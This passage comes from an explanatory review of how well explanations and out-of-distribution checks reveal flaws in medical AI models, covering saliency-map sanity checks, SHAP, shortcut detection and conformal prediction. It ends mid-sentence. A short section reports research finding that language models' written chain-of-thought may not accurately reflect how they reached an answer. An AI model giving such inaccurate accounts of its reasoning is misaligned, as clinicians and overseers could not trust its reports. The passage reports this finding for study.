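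The team also tried to automate the check. They gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, an explanation of the risk model and a description of each of 132 small pieces of tissue, and asked it to predict whether the risk model's score would be high or low. The AUC was 0.62 with the detailed explanation and the same with a crude one, that tumour cells raise the score and immune cells lower it. With an irrelevant explanation about cows and camels, it was 0.55. On the 29 pieces with the most extreme scores, the AUC was 0.79 with the detailed explanation and 0.77 with the crude one. The method can therefore reject a very bad explanation, but it could not show that the detailed explanation was better than the crude one. Some of the errors may also come from GPT-4o, which does not interpret medical images reliably.

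### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In the pneumonia and COVID-19 studies, the researchers had reason to suspect the source of the images. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when auditors have no such suspicion.

The researchers trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a shortcut (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images caused the model to assign more than 85% of them to that class. They then compared these models' explanations with those of normal models, using feature attributions, concept methods and lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction.

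When the researchers knew what to look for, feature attributions and concept methods could detect the tag and the stripes, but were less effective at detecting the blur. When they looked only at images without the shortcut, as an unsuspecting auditor might, no method reliably distinguished the faulty models from the normal ones. If an X-ray has no tag, the model can't use one, so the heatmap can look normal. Feature attributions also raised false alarms by highlighting a tag even when the model did not rely on it.

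The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, none of the explanations helped them detect the fault. With a warning, only the concept method helped, and only for visible shortcuts.

This is a serious problem for the fourth view, because a fault that affects one patient group may well be one that nobody suspects. But the participants were not physicians judging a medical model, and reading explanations is only part of an audit. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, claims that some post hoc explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. Both papers could compare models with and without a shortcut, whereas an auditor usually has only the model under review.

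Counterfactual images reduce the problem, because the generator can change any part of the picture and nobody has to choose a feature in advance. That is how the skin audit found the effect of darker skin. Clustering helps as well, by bringing unusual cases to the auditors' attention. But both still depend on what people notice:

- The dermatologists could record only differences that they could see and describe, so they may have missed patterns that matter to a network but not to a person.
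- An unusual cluster may reflect a rare but valid medical sign, and a physician has to decide which it is.
- If a model uses a shortcut for most patients, the shortcut looks normal and may not stand out as a cluster at all.
- The software can search for a concept only after someone has supplied examples of it.

Zech and colleagues had this difficulty at Mount Sinai. A network could tell emergency patients' X-rays from those of ward patients without error. The team did not notice that the emergency department's scanners stored images with black and white reversed until they looked through the X-rays.

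To confirm that a model relies on a visible shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues advise auditors to use images that contain the shortcut. An audit team should therefore collect images from every hospital, scanner and patient group that the system will be used with. If the sample lacks portable X-rays or images of dark skin, even a perfect explanation method may not reveal how the model treats them.

### From a finding to a written limit

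An audit finding is usually about a feature, such as a chest drain or a pink tint, but a limit on use has to name patients or conditions that staff can recognise. So the team needs to work out which patients have or lack the feature and how often the model is wrong for them. The skin audit showed that darker surrounding skin pushed predictions towards cancer, but not how many dark-skinned patients would get a wrong diagnosis. To find out, someone would have to test the classifiers on those patients.

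The team also has to separate possible causes, because the limit on use should specify the camera and lighting if poor lighting is responsible, but the patient group if skin tone is. Photographing the same dark-skinned patients in different light would help distinguish the two.

For the collapsed-lung model described earlier, a written limit might read:

> Clinicians should not use this system to rule out a collapsed lung in patients without a chest drain. Its AUC was 0.94 in patients with a drain and 0.77 in those without one. A radiologist should read their X-rays without the system. This limit applies until a new version passes a test in untreated patients.

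Staff can see from this which patients the limit covers, what to do instead and what evidence would lift it. They can also see when a limit is not enough. Most patients who need a first diagnosis have no drain, so a hospital that wanted the model for first diagnosis should not use it at all.

For the pneumonia model, the limit could be that clinicians may not use the score to decide whether to admit patients with asthma. The model looks safe for these patients in past records, so the team would have to rely on the experiment of switching asthma on and off, and on physicians' knowledge of how hospitals treat asthmatics.

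The developer can put the limit in the instructions, where the FDA already recommends reporting such weaknesses. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues want regulators to check how performance differs by skin tone, lighting and camera type, and whether the test data resemble the patients the system will be used on. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* adds that counterfactual images need to be open to audit for safety oversight and documentation, so the developer should keep the images that revealed a limit for later reviewers.

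A limit that appears only in a manual protects patients only if busy staff remember it. The software can withhold the prediction automatically when the trait that defines the excluded group is in the patient's record, as age usually is. If the trait isn't recorded, as with skin tone in many hospitals, someone has to check for it before using the system.

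## Do explanations show what the model uses?

A doctor who checks predictions one at a time can reject those made for a bad reason only if the explanation shows the model's real reason. Auditors can follow up with experiments, but they need the explanation to point them to the right feature.

Faithfulness is hard to measure because, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) points out, nobody knows what the correct heatmap looks like. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly. They scramble the model, delete the inputs the explanation highlights, or generate the explanation again, and see what changes.

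### Scrambling the model

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced these weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrew the heatmap after each step. Once all the weights are random, nothing the network learned remains, so a faithful heatmap should look very different.

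Grad-CAM's heatmaps changed, but those from Guided Backprop, which traces only positive influences back through the network, stayed almost the same. Guided Backprop's heatmaps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks the outlines in a picture without using a model.

In a second test, the team trained the network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. If an explanation of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on random diagnoses, it can't be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis. Guided Backprop's heatmaps did change this time, but they still highlighted sensible-looking parts of the image.

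*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight heatmap methods by scrambling the learned weights of networks that read chest X-rays. A method passed if its heatmap for the scrambled network differed from the original at least as much as heatmaps of two random X-rays usually differ from each other. Five methods failed on X-rays of collapsed lungs, and two failed on pneumonia. Grad-CAM passed on both. XRAI, which highlights whole regions, marked the diseased area best of the eight but failed both times, so the heatmaps that best matched the disease were not the ones most closely tied to what the network had learned.

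Guided Backprop passed on both sets of X-rays, although it had failed in 2018. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* argues that the result depends on the task and the images. Its test used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape. A good method should highlight a different object for each network, and Guided Backprop did.

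If an explanation method fails a scrambling test, that is a good reason not to use it for that task. Passing is weaker evidence in the method's favor, because a heatmap that changes completely when the network is scrambled can still have highlighted the wrong thing beforehand.

### Deleting what the explanation highlights

If a network relies on a region, removing that region should change its prediction. Suppose a network gives an X-ray a score of 3.0 for collapsed lung. The score falls to 1.2 when a tester removes the 10% of pixels that the heatmap ranks highest, but only to 2.8 when the tester instead removes the 10% ranked lowest. The drops are 1.8 and 0.2, so the highest-ranked pixels matter more to the score. The two drops would be about equal if the heatmap carried no information.

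*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of heatmaps for mammograms, uses a version of this test. It removes between 1% and 20% of the breast pixels and averages the difference between the two drops over five amounts:

gain = (1/5) Σ [drop(most highlighted) − drop(least highlighted)]

The tester also has to decide what replaces the missing pixels. A black square is a poor choice because the network's training images may never have included one, so the square itself could lower the score. The mammogram audit fills each gap with values estimated from neighbouring pixels.

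*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, describes a better option for vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and calculate how the patches relate to each other. The tester can make the network ignore certain patches without having to replace them. According to the paper, this is not yet common practice in medical imaging. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which researchers deleted the features that the explanations highlighted, then retrained the model. Several explanation methods did little better than a random ranking of the features.

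In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, Brima and Atemkeng (2024) scored how well the regions highlighted by each method preserved the information behind a prediction. Random masks sometimes scored higher than established heatmap methods. Brima and Atemkeng urge caution with the measure. When a random mask scores higher, either the heatmap or the test may be flawed.

### Highlighting the disease is a different test

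Many studies instead compare heatmaps with a radiologist's outline of the disease. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested seven heatmap methods on ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and three others outlined it again to show how closely experts agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its overlap with the first outlines was on average 26.6% lower than the second group's, and 76.2% lower for lung lesions.

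The network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, very well, with an AUC of 0.969. But the hottest point of the heatmap fell on the device in only 36% of the X-rays, so a radiologist looking at the heatmap could easily miss that the network was responding to a device such as a chest drain.

Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* presents the study as a warning about heatmaps. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* reports a similar result. A radiologist examined 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans and found that only 37 highlighted the right slice and none pointed accurately to the core of the lesion.

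These figures measure plausibility more than faithfulness. When a heatmap misses a lesion, it may be misrepresenting what the network used, or the network may have used something other than the lesion. Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to tell which.

The mammogram audit tests whether the network relies on the lesion by filling it in with surrounding tissue and measuring the drop in the network's score. It then does the same for up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. If filling in the lesion causes a larger drop than filling in the other regions, the network relies on the lesion, and a heatmap that leaves it out is unfaithful.

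### Repeating the explanation

Arun and colleagues trained the same type of network twice from different random starting points and compared the heatmaps using a similarity score, where 1 means identical. For collapsed lungs, the heatmap methods scored between 0.18 and 0.64, while networks trained to outline the collapsed lung directly scored 0.98. For pneumonia, the heatmap methods scored between 0.27 and 0.84. If a hospital installs a retrained version of a model, its clinicians could therefore see quite different heatmaps for the same patients.

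This is awkward for users, but it does not prove that the heatmaps are unfaithful, because the two networks may have learned to use different features. High stability is also weak evidence that heatmaps are faithful. An edge detector would produce the same picture every time, whatever the network had learned, and XRAI, the most stable method here, had failed the scrambling test.

Repeating an explanation without retraining the model is more informative. LIME creates its altered copies of a patient's data at random, so two runs can give different weights. The model is the same in both runs, so any difference must come from LIME.

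### When two inputs move together

Doctors measure creatinine and urea, two waste products in the blood, to see how well the kidneys are working. The two usually rise together, so it is hard to say how much of a model's prediction to attribute to each.

Suppose a model receives creatinine and urea but uses only creatinine. It predicts a 30% risk if creatinine is high and 10% if it is normal. Half of the reference patients have high creatinine, half have high urea, and 90% of those with high urea also have high creatinine. The doctor's patient has high values for both.

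To share out the credit, SHAP has to work out what the model would predict if it knew only the urea. There are two common ways to do this:

- Interventional SHAP fills in creatinine from all the reference patients, whatever their urea. Half of them have high creatinine, so the average prediction is 20%.
- Conditional SHAP fills in creatinine only from reference patients who also have high urea. The average prediction is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 10, or 28%.

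| Version | Nothing known | Urea only | Creatinine only | Both | Share for urea | Share for creatinine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% | 0 points | 10 points |
| Conditional | 20% | 28% | 30% | 30% | 4 points | 6 points |

With conditional SHAP, urea adds 8 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes after creatinine, so its average share is 4. Both versions are correct, but interventional SHAP shows which inputs the model's calculation uses, while conditional SHAP shows how much knowing each value helps us predict the model's output.

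If the laboratory reports that the urea sample was spoiled, the doctor needs interventional SHAP, which shows that the mistake doesn't matter. An auditor may prefer conditional SHAP. Suppose a model ignores which hospital a patient attends but uses the type of scanner, which differs between hospitals. Interventional SHAP would give the hospital no credit, but conditional SHAP would give it some, which would alert the auditor that the hospital's patients get different scores.

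Another weakness of interventional SHAP is that it can combine values that never occur together, such as pregnancy and an age of 85. The explanation then depends partly on the model's prediction for a patient unlike any in its training data.

Retraining can also change which inputs a model relies on. If creatinine and urea predict the outcome equally well, one version may rely on creatinine and the next on urea. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can accurately reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and order every input. They report unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Conditional SHAP does not solve this when the inputs have equal effects.

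One proposed remedy is to average the explanations of at least 25 retrained models and report a tie when two inputs are interchangeable. A tie between creatinine and urea would summarize the data fairly, but it would not show a doctor which of them the hospital's own model uses.

### What the impossibility results prove

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on methods with two properties. First, the inputs' shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the reference patients. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's share depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have these properties. Integrated Gradients calculates each input's share by adding up the model's sensitivity to that input along a path from a baseline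 case to the patient.

An input can have the same SHAP value in two models even if changing it would move their predictions in opposite directions. Suppose two models predict risk only from potassium, which is dangerous when it is either too high or too low. Both predict a 20% risk for a patient and average 12% over the reference patients, so potassium's SHAP value is +8 percentage points in both. But near this patient's potassium level, the first model's prediction rises with potassium and the second model's falls. A doctor who reads "+8" and concludes that a lower potassium level would reduce the predicted risk would be right only about the first model.

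The theorem generalises this example. Take any two ways in which a model might respond to small changes in an input. If the model can take flexible enough forms, as a neural network can, there are two models that respond in those two ways and have the same share for that input. Suppose someone tries to tell them apart from the shares alone. In the worst case:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Here sensitivity is the chance of recognising one kind of response and specificity is the chance of recognising the other. A coin toss gives 0.5 for each, so it does just as well.

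This result covers the worst case, and explanation methods might work better on the models that hospitals use. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ordinary networks on eight standard datasets. They tested whether SHAP and Integrated Gradients could show which direction of change in an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. Both methods performed about as well as guessing. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did better on tabular data, but none did much better than guessing on images.

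The theorem does not rule out every use of explanations. SHAP gives the right answer for linear models, in which each input has a fixed weight. The gradient is reliable for very small changes. The proof also requires an input with more than a few possible values, so it does not cover a yes-or-no input such as asthma. Someone with access to the model can also change the input and rerun the model, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. In their experiments, the results from 20 altered copies per input were enough to serve as the correct answer. Changing a potassium value is easy, and the auditors used the same method when they shifted the colours of skin photographs.

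### Explanations can be less faithful for one group

An explanation method can be faithful on average but misleading for a small patient group, just as a model can be accurate on average but inaccurate for such a group. For example, a simple model trained to imitate a complex one may match it less closely for a small group, because most of its training cases come from larger groups.

*When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 study by Balagopalan and colleagues, who trained readable models to imitate unreadable ones. They found that the imitation was closer for some groups than for others.

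Cornelis and colleagues describe an example from Dai and colleagues (2022) in which a model relies on a misleading feature for both sexes. Its explanations show this feature for men, so doctors overrule the bad predictions. For women, the explanations highlight medically sensible features, so doctors accept the bad predictions and misdiagnose more women. Providing explanations for both sexes therefore widens the gap in misdiagnosis between them.

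Cornelis and colleagues proved that adding personal attributes to a model can leave its accuracy unchanged for every group while making its explanations better for some groups and worse for others. They also trained networks on intensive care records to predict how long patients would stay, with and without age and race as inputs. They generated explanations with Integrated Gradients, then tested them by removing the highest-ranked inputs and measuring how much the predictions changed. A larger change means the explanation had identified inputs that mattered.

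| Patient group | Patients | Change in prediction quality | Change in explanation quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, over 45 | 8,379 | +0.002 | −0.091 |
| White, 18 to 45 | 1,197 | +0.002 | +0.122 |
| Non-white, over 45 | 3,044 | +0.011 | −0.050 |
| Non-white, 18 to 45 | 717 | +0.021 | +0.044 |

The first change is the fall in squared error, and the second is the rise in squared movement. Predictions improved for all four groups, but explanations got worse for both older groups. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the worse explanations. A second test, which kept only the top-ranked inputs, showed better explanations for every group, but its results varied too much for a reliable conclusion.

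These gaps are also hard to confirm. The team asked whether adding age and race improved results by at least 0.002 in every group when the model only had to predict whether a stay would exceed three days. Even with 13,337 patients, any test could be wrong at least 40% of the time in the worst case, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Checking explanations group by group is therefore limited by the same shortage of patients as checking accuracy.

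A heatmap could miss more lesions in dense breasts than in others because of the image, the network or the heatmap method. The image could be the cause because dense tissue looks white on a mammogram, as tumours do. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* compares each heatmap method with a simple filter that marks small bright spots without using a network. If the gap in missed lesions between dense and other breasts is larger for a method than for the filter, the image alone does not explain it. The paper then repeats the comparison with scrambled networks to see whether the gap depends on what the network has learned.

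### Written rationales

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought. Unlike an explanation added afterwards, these steps could be part of the real calculation, because the model uses the text it has already written when it produces the answer.

The reasoning steps a model shows may not be a full or accurate record of how it reached its answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, cite studies in which the two did not match. They add that users often see only a summary by a smaller model, or a label such as "analysing", instead of the steps. They argue that developers should discourage people from asking models for reasons. Their paper is a conceptual argument with medicine as its main example, and it does not include a new experiment.

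The exam-question study by Afolabi and colleagues tested whether the stated reasons affected the answer. Blanking out the material for a step changed the answer only about 10% of the time. A tester can also do the reverse, changing a fact that matters and checking whether the rationale mentions it.

Suppose a tester writes two versions of a patient's notes that differ only in age, 58 or 88, and runs each 20 times because a language model can give different answers to the same question. In this hypothetical example, the model recommends intensive care 18 times for the younger patient and six times for the older one. If the rationales for the older patient mention only kidney function, which was the same in both versions, they omit age, the reason for the difference, and a doctor who read just one of them would find nothing wrong with it.

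A rationale may mention age simply because age is in the notes, so the tester also has to check whether changing the age changes the model's answer.

### What readable models avoid, and what remains

A readable model calculates risk from the same curves it shows the doctor, so scrambling the model also scrambles the curves. There is no separate explanation method that could be less faithful for one patient group than for another. A curve also avoids the potassium problem, because the doctor can see whether the risk rises or falls on either side of the patient's value.

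But correlated inputs are still a problem. Caraker and colleagues find that it is most extreme for lasso, a readable form of regression that drops redundant inputs. Lasso may keep creatinine and give urea no weight, then do the opposite after retraining. Other readable models may split the credit between the two.

Suppose three models start from a baseline log-odds of −2.2 and add a fixed amount for each unit by which creatinine or urea exceeds the average. The figures are invented:

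| Weights | Both one unit above average | Urea two units above average, creatinine average |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine 0.8, urea 0 | 19.8% | 10.0% |
| Creatinine 0.4, urea 0.4 | 19.8% | 19.8% |
| Creatinine 0, urea 0.8 | 19.8% | 35.4% |

The three models make the same prediction for the typical patient, whose creatinine and urea rise together. Their predictions differ for the patient in the last column, who might be bleeding from the stomach. Such bleeding can raise urea much more than creatinine. If the records contain few such patients, all three models will look equally accurate. A doctor can tell from the weights which model the hospital has, but has to know about stomach bleeding to realise that the choice matters.

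## Do explanations reveal patients unlike those the model learned from?

A readable model shows the doctor how it would score the patient with stomach bleeding, but not how many similar patients it learned from. An explanation describes how a model got from the inputs to the prediction, so even a perfectly faithful one can look normal for an out-of-distribution patient. *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* notes that such a patient may differ from the training population in one variable or only in a combination of variables, and that the model may still return a risk score that looks routine.

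### A child in a model of adults

The pneumonia data that Caruana and colleagues used in 2015 covered patients aged 18 to 106. In their model, the age curve is flat below 50, where it subtracts about 0.27 from the log-odds of death. If a hospital ran the model on a four-year-old, the child would get the same −0.27 as a 30-year-old, because the curve comes from decision trees, which treat any age below the lowest in the data like the lowest. That adjustment alone would lower a predicted risk of 10.0% to 7.8%.

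The explanation would show that young age lowered the risk. It would be faithful, because the model did subtract 0.27, and plausible, because young adults survive pneumonia more often than old people do. But the data contain no children, so they don't support the score for a child.

Other inputs could mislead the doctor in the opposite direction. The model's curve for breathing rate climbs between 28 and 60 breaths a minute, and a healthy one-year-old may take 35. The explanation would list the child's fast breathing as a danger sign, which also looks sensible unless the doctor remembers that the curve describes adults.

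SHAP would not solve this. It compares the child with reference patients, who are all adults here. Its formula does not include how many training patients resembled the child, so a share of −2 percentage points looks the same whether the model learned from 3,000 such patients or none.

### Showing how many patients lie at each value

Under the age curve, Caruana and colleagues drew a second graph showing how many training patients there were at each age. Most were between 60 and 90, very few were over 95, and none were under 18. A doctor who saw that being 4 years old lowered a patient's predicted risk, and that no training patients were under 18, would know to ignore the age score.

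The instructions could also protect children by stating that the model is for adults, but this works only for gaps that somebody knows about. The heart-rate curve revealed one that surprised even the researchers. It showed high risk for very slow and very fast heart rates, but almost no variation in risk between 40 and 120 beats a minute. When the researchers checked the data, they found that no patient had a recorded heart rate in that range. Instead, 91% of patients had a 0, apparently because hospitals had entered 0 both for rates they considered normal and for rates nobody had measured.

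If another hospital enters every patient's actual pulse, a patient with a normal pulse of 80 would be out-of-distribution, but the model would still assign a score from its curve. A list of contributions would include that score without showing that no patients in the training data had that pulse.

Caruana and colleagues would show a graph of patient numbers beside every curve when a hospital uses the model. They also drew error bars by refitting the model on 100 random samples of the patients. These bars are less reliable than the graph as a warning of missing data, because none of the samples contains a child. All 100 versions may extend the same flat line below age 18, so the bars could be narrow at ages with no data.

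### Heatmaps at a new hospital

An X-ray has no named inputs to count, so a radiologist would have to judge from the heatmap whether the network is handling an unfamiliar image badly. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether heatmaps show this. They trained a DenseNet, which builds up its reading from small local patterns, and a vision transformer on X-rays from NIH. They then tested both networks on 21,834 other NIH X-rays, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether a particular finding was present.

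At Stanford, both networks still ranked patients fairly well, but the thresholds chosen at NIH no longer worked. The DenseNet's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42% to under 1%. Across the three sites, between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms.

Radiologists had outlined 520 findings on the Stanford X-rays. The hottest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside the outline for 57.5% of the findings with the DenseNet and 38.1% with the transformer. When other radiologists marked the most representative point of each finding, the point fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

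To turn heatmaps into an automatic warning, the team measured how strongly the heat was concentrated on the chest, which they called anatomical enrichment:

E = (heat inside the chest / heat in the whole image) / (area of the chest / area of the whole image)

If the chest covers 60% of an X-ray and contains 90% of the heat, E is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If the heat is spread evenly over the image, E is 1. If wrong predictions tended to have a low E, a hospital could use E to pick them out.

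The team compared enrichment with the model's own confidence, which they measured as the gap in log-odds between the prediction and the threshold. With a threshold of 20%, a prediction of 60% has a margin of 1.79, while a prediction of 22% has a margin of only 0.12. The table gives the DenseNet's AUC for telling correct flags from false alarms:

| Site | Enrichment | Confidence margin |
|---|---|---|
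| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

For the transformer at NIH, the figures were 0.524 for enrichment and 0.660 for the margin. Confidence helped modestly in identifying errors, but enrichment usually did not help, apparently because false alarms also come from patterns in the chest. With the DenseNet, typical enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong flags.

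The team also tested whether enrichment helped when combined with confidence. They fitted a formula at NIH that combined the margin with a check on whether the network gave the same answer for a mirror image of the X-ray, then added enrichment to it. The results rule out, with 95% confidence, an AUC improvement of more than 0.011 for either network at any site.

In Hanoi, adding enrichment lowered the DenseNet's AUC by 0.023. At NIH, among predictions with similar confidence, those with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong, so the formula treated concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, such predictions were more often right. LIME and SHAP also became more informative there, so the change was not limited to Grad-CAM. Chapagai and colleagues think much of the change came from the mix of findings at each hospital. Refitting the formula with labelled X-rays from Hanoi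 corrected the direction of the relationship but did not clearly improve the detection of false alarms. Local refitting did improve the detection of missed findings, raising the AUC by up to 0.052 at Stanford.

This is strong evidence against using heatmap concentration as an error alarm, but it covers only one property of a heatmap. A chest drain and a collapsed lung are both in the chest, so a heatmap on either could have the same enrichment, but a radiologist would see the difference. No radiologists read the heatmaps in the study, so it cannot show how well people would catch errors with them. Software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, so some of the apparent false alarms in the NIH data may have been correct. Stanford had few cases of some findings, including only 16 collapsed lungs.

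### Confidence and abstention

A hospital can use confidence by withholding predictions that fall too close to the threshold, a practice called abstention. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of the DenseNet's flags reduced the share that were false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it only to 50.3%.

A common form of abstention uses two thresholds. Suppose a model estimates the risk of glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, and the thresholds are 10% and 60%. A patient at 4% gets a negative prediction, one at 80% gets a positive prediction, and one at 30% gets no prediction and goes to an eye specialist. *Two Machine Learning Models to Economize Glaucoma Screening Programs* reports that this approach reduced both missed cases and false alarms, but left many patients without a prediction.

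Abstention of this kind catches patients who are hard to classify, but it can miss an out-of-distribution patient whose predicted risk is far from either threshold. Suppose a model calculates the log-odds of death as −2 + 0.05 × urea. A patient with a urea of 20 has a predicted risk of 27%. If a typing error turns 20 into 200, the implausible value raises the predicted risk to 99.97%.

Neural networks can fail in the same way. In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) multiplied one value in each patient's intensive care record by 10, 100 or 1,000 and tested whether low confidence would identify the altered records. On one database, a simple network's confidence had an AUC of 0.405 for a factor of 10, 0.271 for 100 and 0.142 for 1,000. An AUC below 0.5 means the network was usually more confident about an altered record than an unaltered one.

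A transformer was less affected by this problem, and its AUC rose from 0.509 to 0.713 as the errors grew. But on artificial data with only two inputs, its confidence still increased in some directions away from the training examples. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* warns of a similar danger in diagnosis, where a model may occasionally mislabel a tumour type missing from its training data as another type with high confidence.

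### Distance from the training population

A more direct approach is to measure how far a patient lies from the training population:

1. The developer calculates the average of each input, how much it varies and how the inputs vary together.
2. The software measures each new patient's distance from the average.
3. If the distance is greater than that of, say, 95% of training patients, the software warns the doctor or withholds the prediction.

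The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes correlations into account. For two inputs measured in standard deviations from their averages, a and b, with correlation ρ, it is:

D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose urea and creatinine have a correlation of 0.9:

| Patient | Urea | Creatinine | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease | +2 | +2 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
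| Stomach bleeding | +2 | 0 | 2.0 | 4.6 |

If urea and creatinine both follow a bell curve, 95% of patients have a Mahalanobis distance below about 2.4. The patient with stomach bleeding is well above that limit. Separate histograms of urea and creatinine would not show this, because neither value is unusual on its own.

Another method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a patient's data into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original from them. If it has to compress urea and creatinine into one number, it will learn that they rise together. It can reproduce a urea of +2 and a creatinine of +2 exactly, but it might turn +2 and 0 into +1 and +1. The squared reconstruction error is then 1² + 1², or 2, compared with 0 for the patient with kidney disease.

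Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, used autoencoders on records from 44,837 patients at three Dutch hospitals. Their models predicted which patients would return to intensive care or die within a week of leaving it. All the models did worse on patients whose reconstruction error was above the 99th percentile, so in this study a very high error was a useful warning that predictions were less reliable.

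The study also includes a prediction error that a distance score may not reveal. At Amsterdam University Medical Center, 2.2% of heart surgery patients returned or died within the week. A model from Maasstad hospital in Rotterdam predicted 6.0% on average, but Maasstad does not perform heart surgery, so its model had no such patients to learn from. A model from OLVG, another Amsterdam hospital, predicted 8.5%, even though OLVG treats many heart surgery patients. At OLVG, 4.3% of them returned or died, about twice the rate at the university hospital. A distance score compares only patients' inputs, so it cannot show that similar patients have better outcomes elsewhere.

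### Large differences and small ones

Azizmalayeri and colleagues compared 24 ways of detecting out-of-distribution patients, including distance and confidence methods, on two American intensive care databases. The table gives the AUC of the best method in each test:

| Training population | Patients to detect | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| eICU database | MIMIC-IV database | 1.00 |
| MIMIC-IV database | eICU database | 0.998 |
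| Heart and vascular unit, MIMIC-IV | Other units | 0.797 |
| Caucasian patients, eICU | Other ethnicities | 0.611 |
| Patients over 70, MIMIC-IV | Younger patients | 0.570 |
| Patients over 70, eICU | Younger patients | 0.517 |

The best methods could tell the databases apart almost perfectly, but differences in how hospitals record data may have made this easier. No method did much better than guessing when the patients came from the same database but differed in age, which is the kind of case that matters most for patient groups.

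Some of the failures may be harmless. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that the groups overlap, and many 65-year-olds have the same blood results as 75-year-olds. But the same results can carry a different risk at a different age. If a developer knows that a model learned only from patients over 70, the software can check the patient's age directly. Detection methods are most valuable for differences that nobody has recorded or thought to check, and their results on this benchmark give little reason to rely on them for subtle differences.

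The pattern is similar for images. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) tested a skin-lesion classifier that was right 92% of the time on images from the same collection as its training images, but 74% of the time on lesion images from another collection. It also labelled every photograph of a face as a vascular lesion, an abnormality of the blood vessels. The Mahalanobis distance, calculated from the network's internal values, identified the faces almost perfectly. For the lesion images from the other collection, its AUC was only 0.58, while the best of the study's three methods reached 0.81.

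Combining several checks helps catch obvious mistakes. In an example from *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness*, researchers gave a chest model an X-ray of a foot, and it returned "no finding". The model's confidence was 0.541, below the limit of 0.768, and the distance was 71.65, above the limit of 55.56. Entropy, another measure of uncertainty, did not flag the image, but the software rejected it because one failed check was enough.

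Newer methods still miss many images. The full version of the method in *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) had an AUC of 0.73 on one set of skin images, about 0.86 on another and 0.91 on tissue slides. Some models, such as those that predict survival time, also don't produce a list of diagnoses with probabilities from which to calculate confidence. In *CURE-OOD* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues introduced what they believe is the first benchmark for detecting out-of-distribution patients in cancer survival prediction, using differences in scanner settings.

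### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives the doctor a list of possible diagnoses that is long enough to include the right one for a chosen share of patients, such as 90%. For example:

1. The developer sets aside 99 patients with confirmed diagnoses, who played no part in training.
2. For each one, the developer subtracts the probability that the model gave the true diagnosis from 1. The result is an error score.
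3. The developer sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest, because 90% of 99 + 1 is 90. Suppose this score is 0.8.
4. For a new patient, the software lists every diagnosis with an error score of 0.8 or less, which means a probability of at least 20%.

If the model gives a patient a 70% probability of pneumonia, 25% of heart failure and 5% of a blood clot, the list of possible diagnoses contains pneumonia and heart failure. If it gives pneumonia 96%, the list contains only pneumonia. A long list is a warning to the doctor that the model cannot narrow down the diagnosis.

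The method guarantees that:

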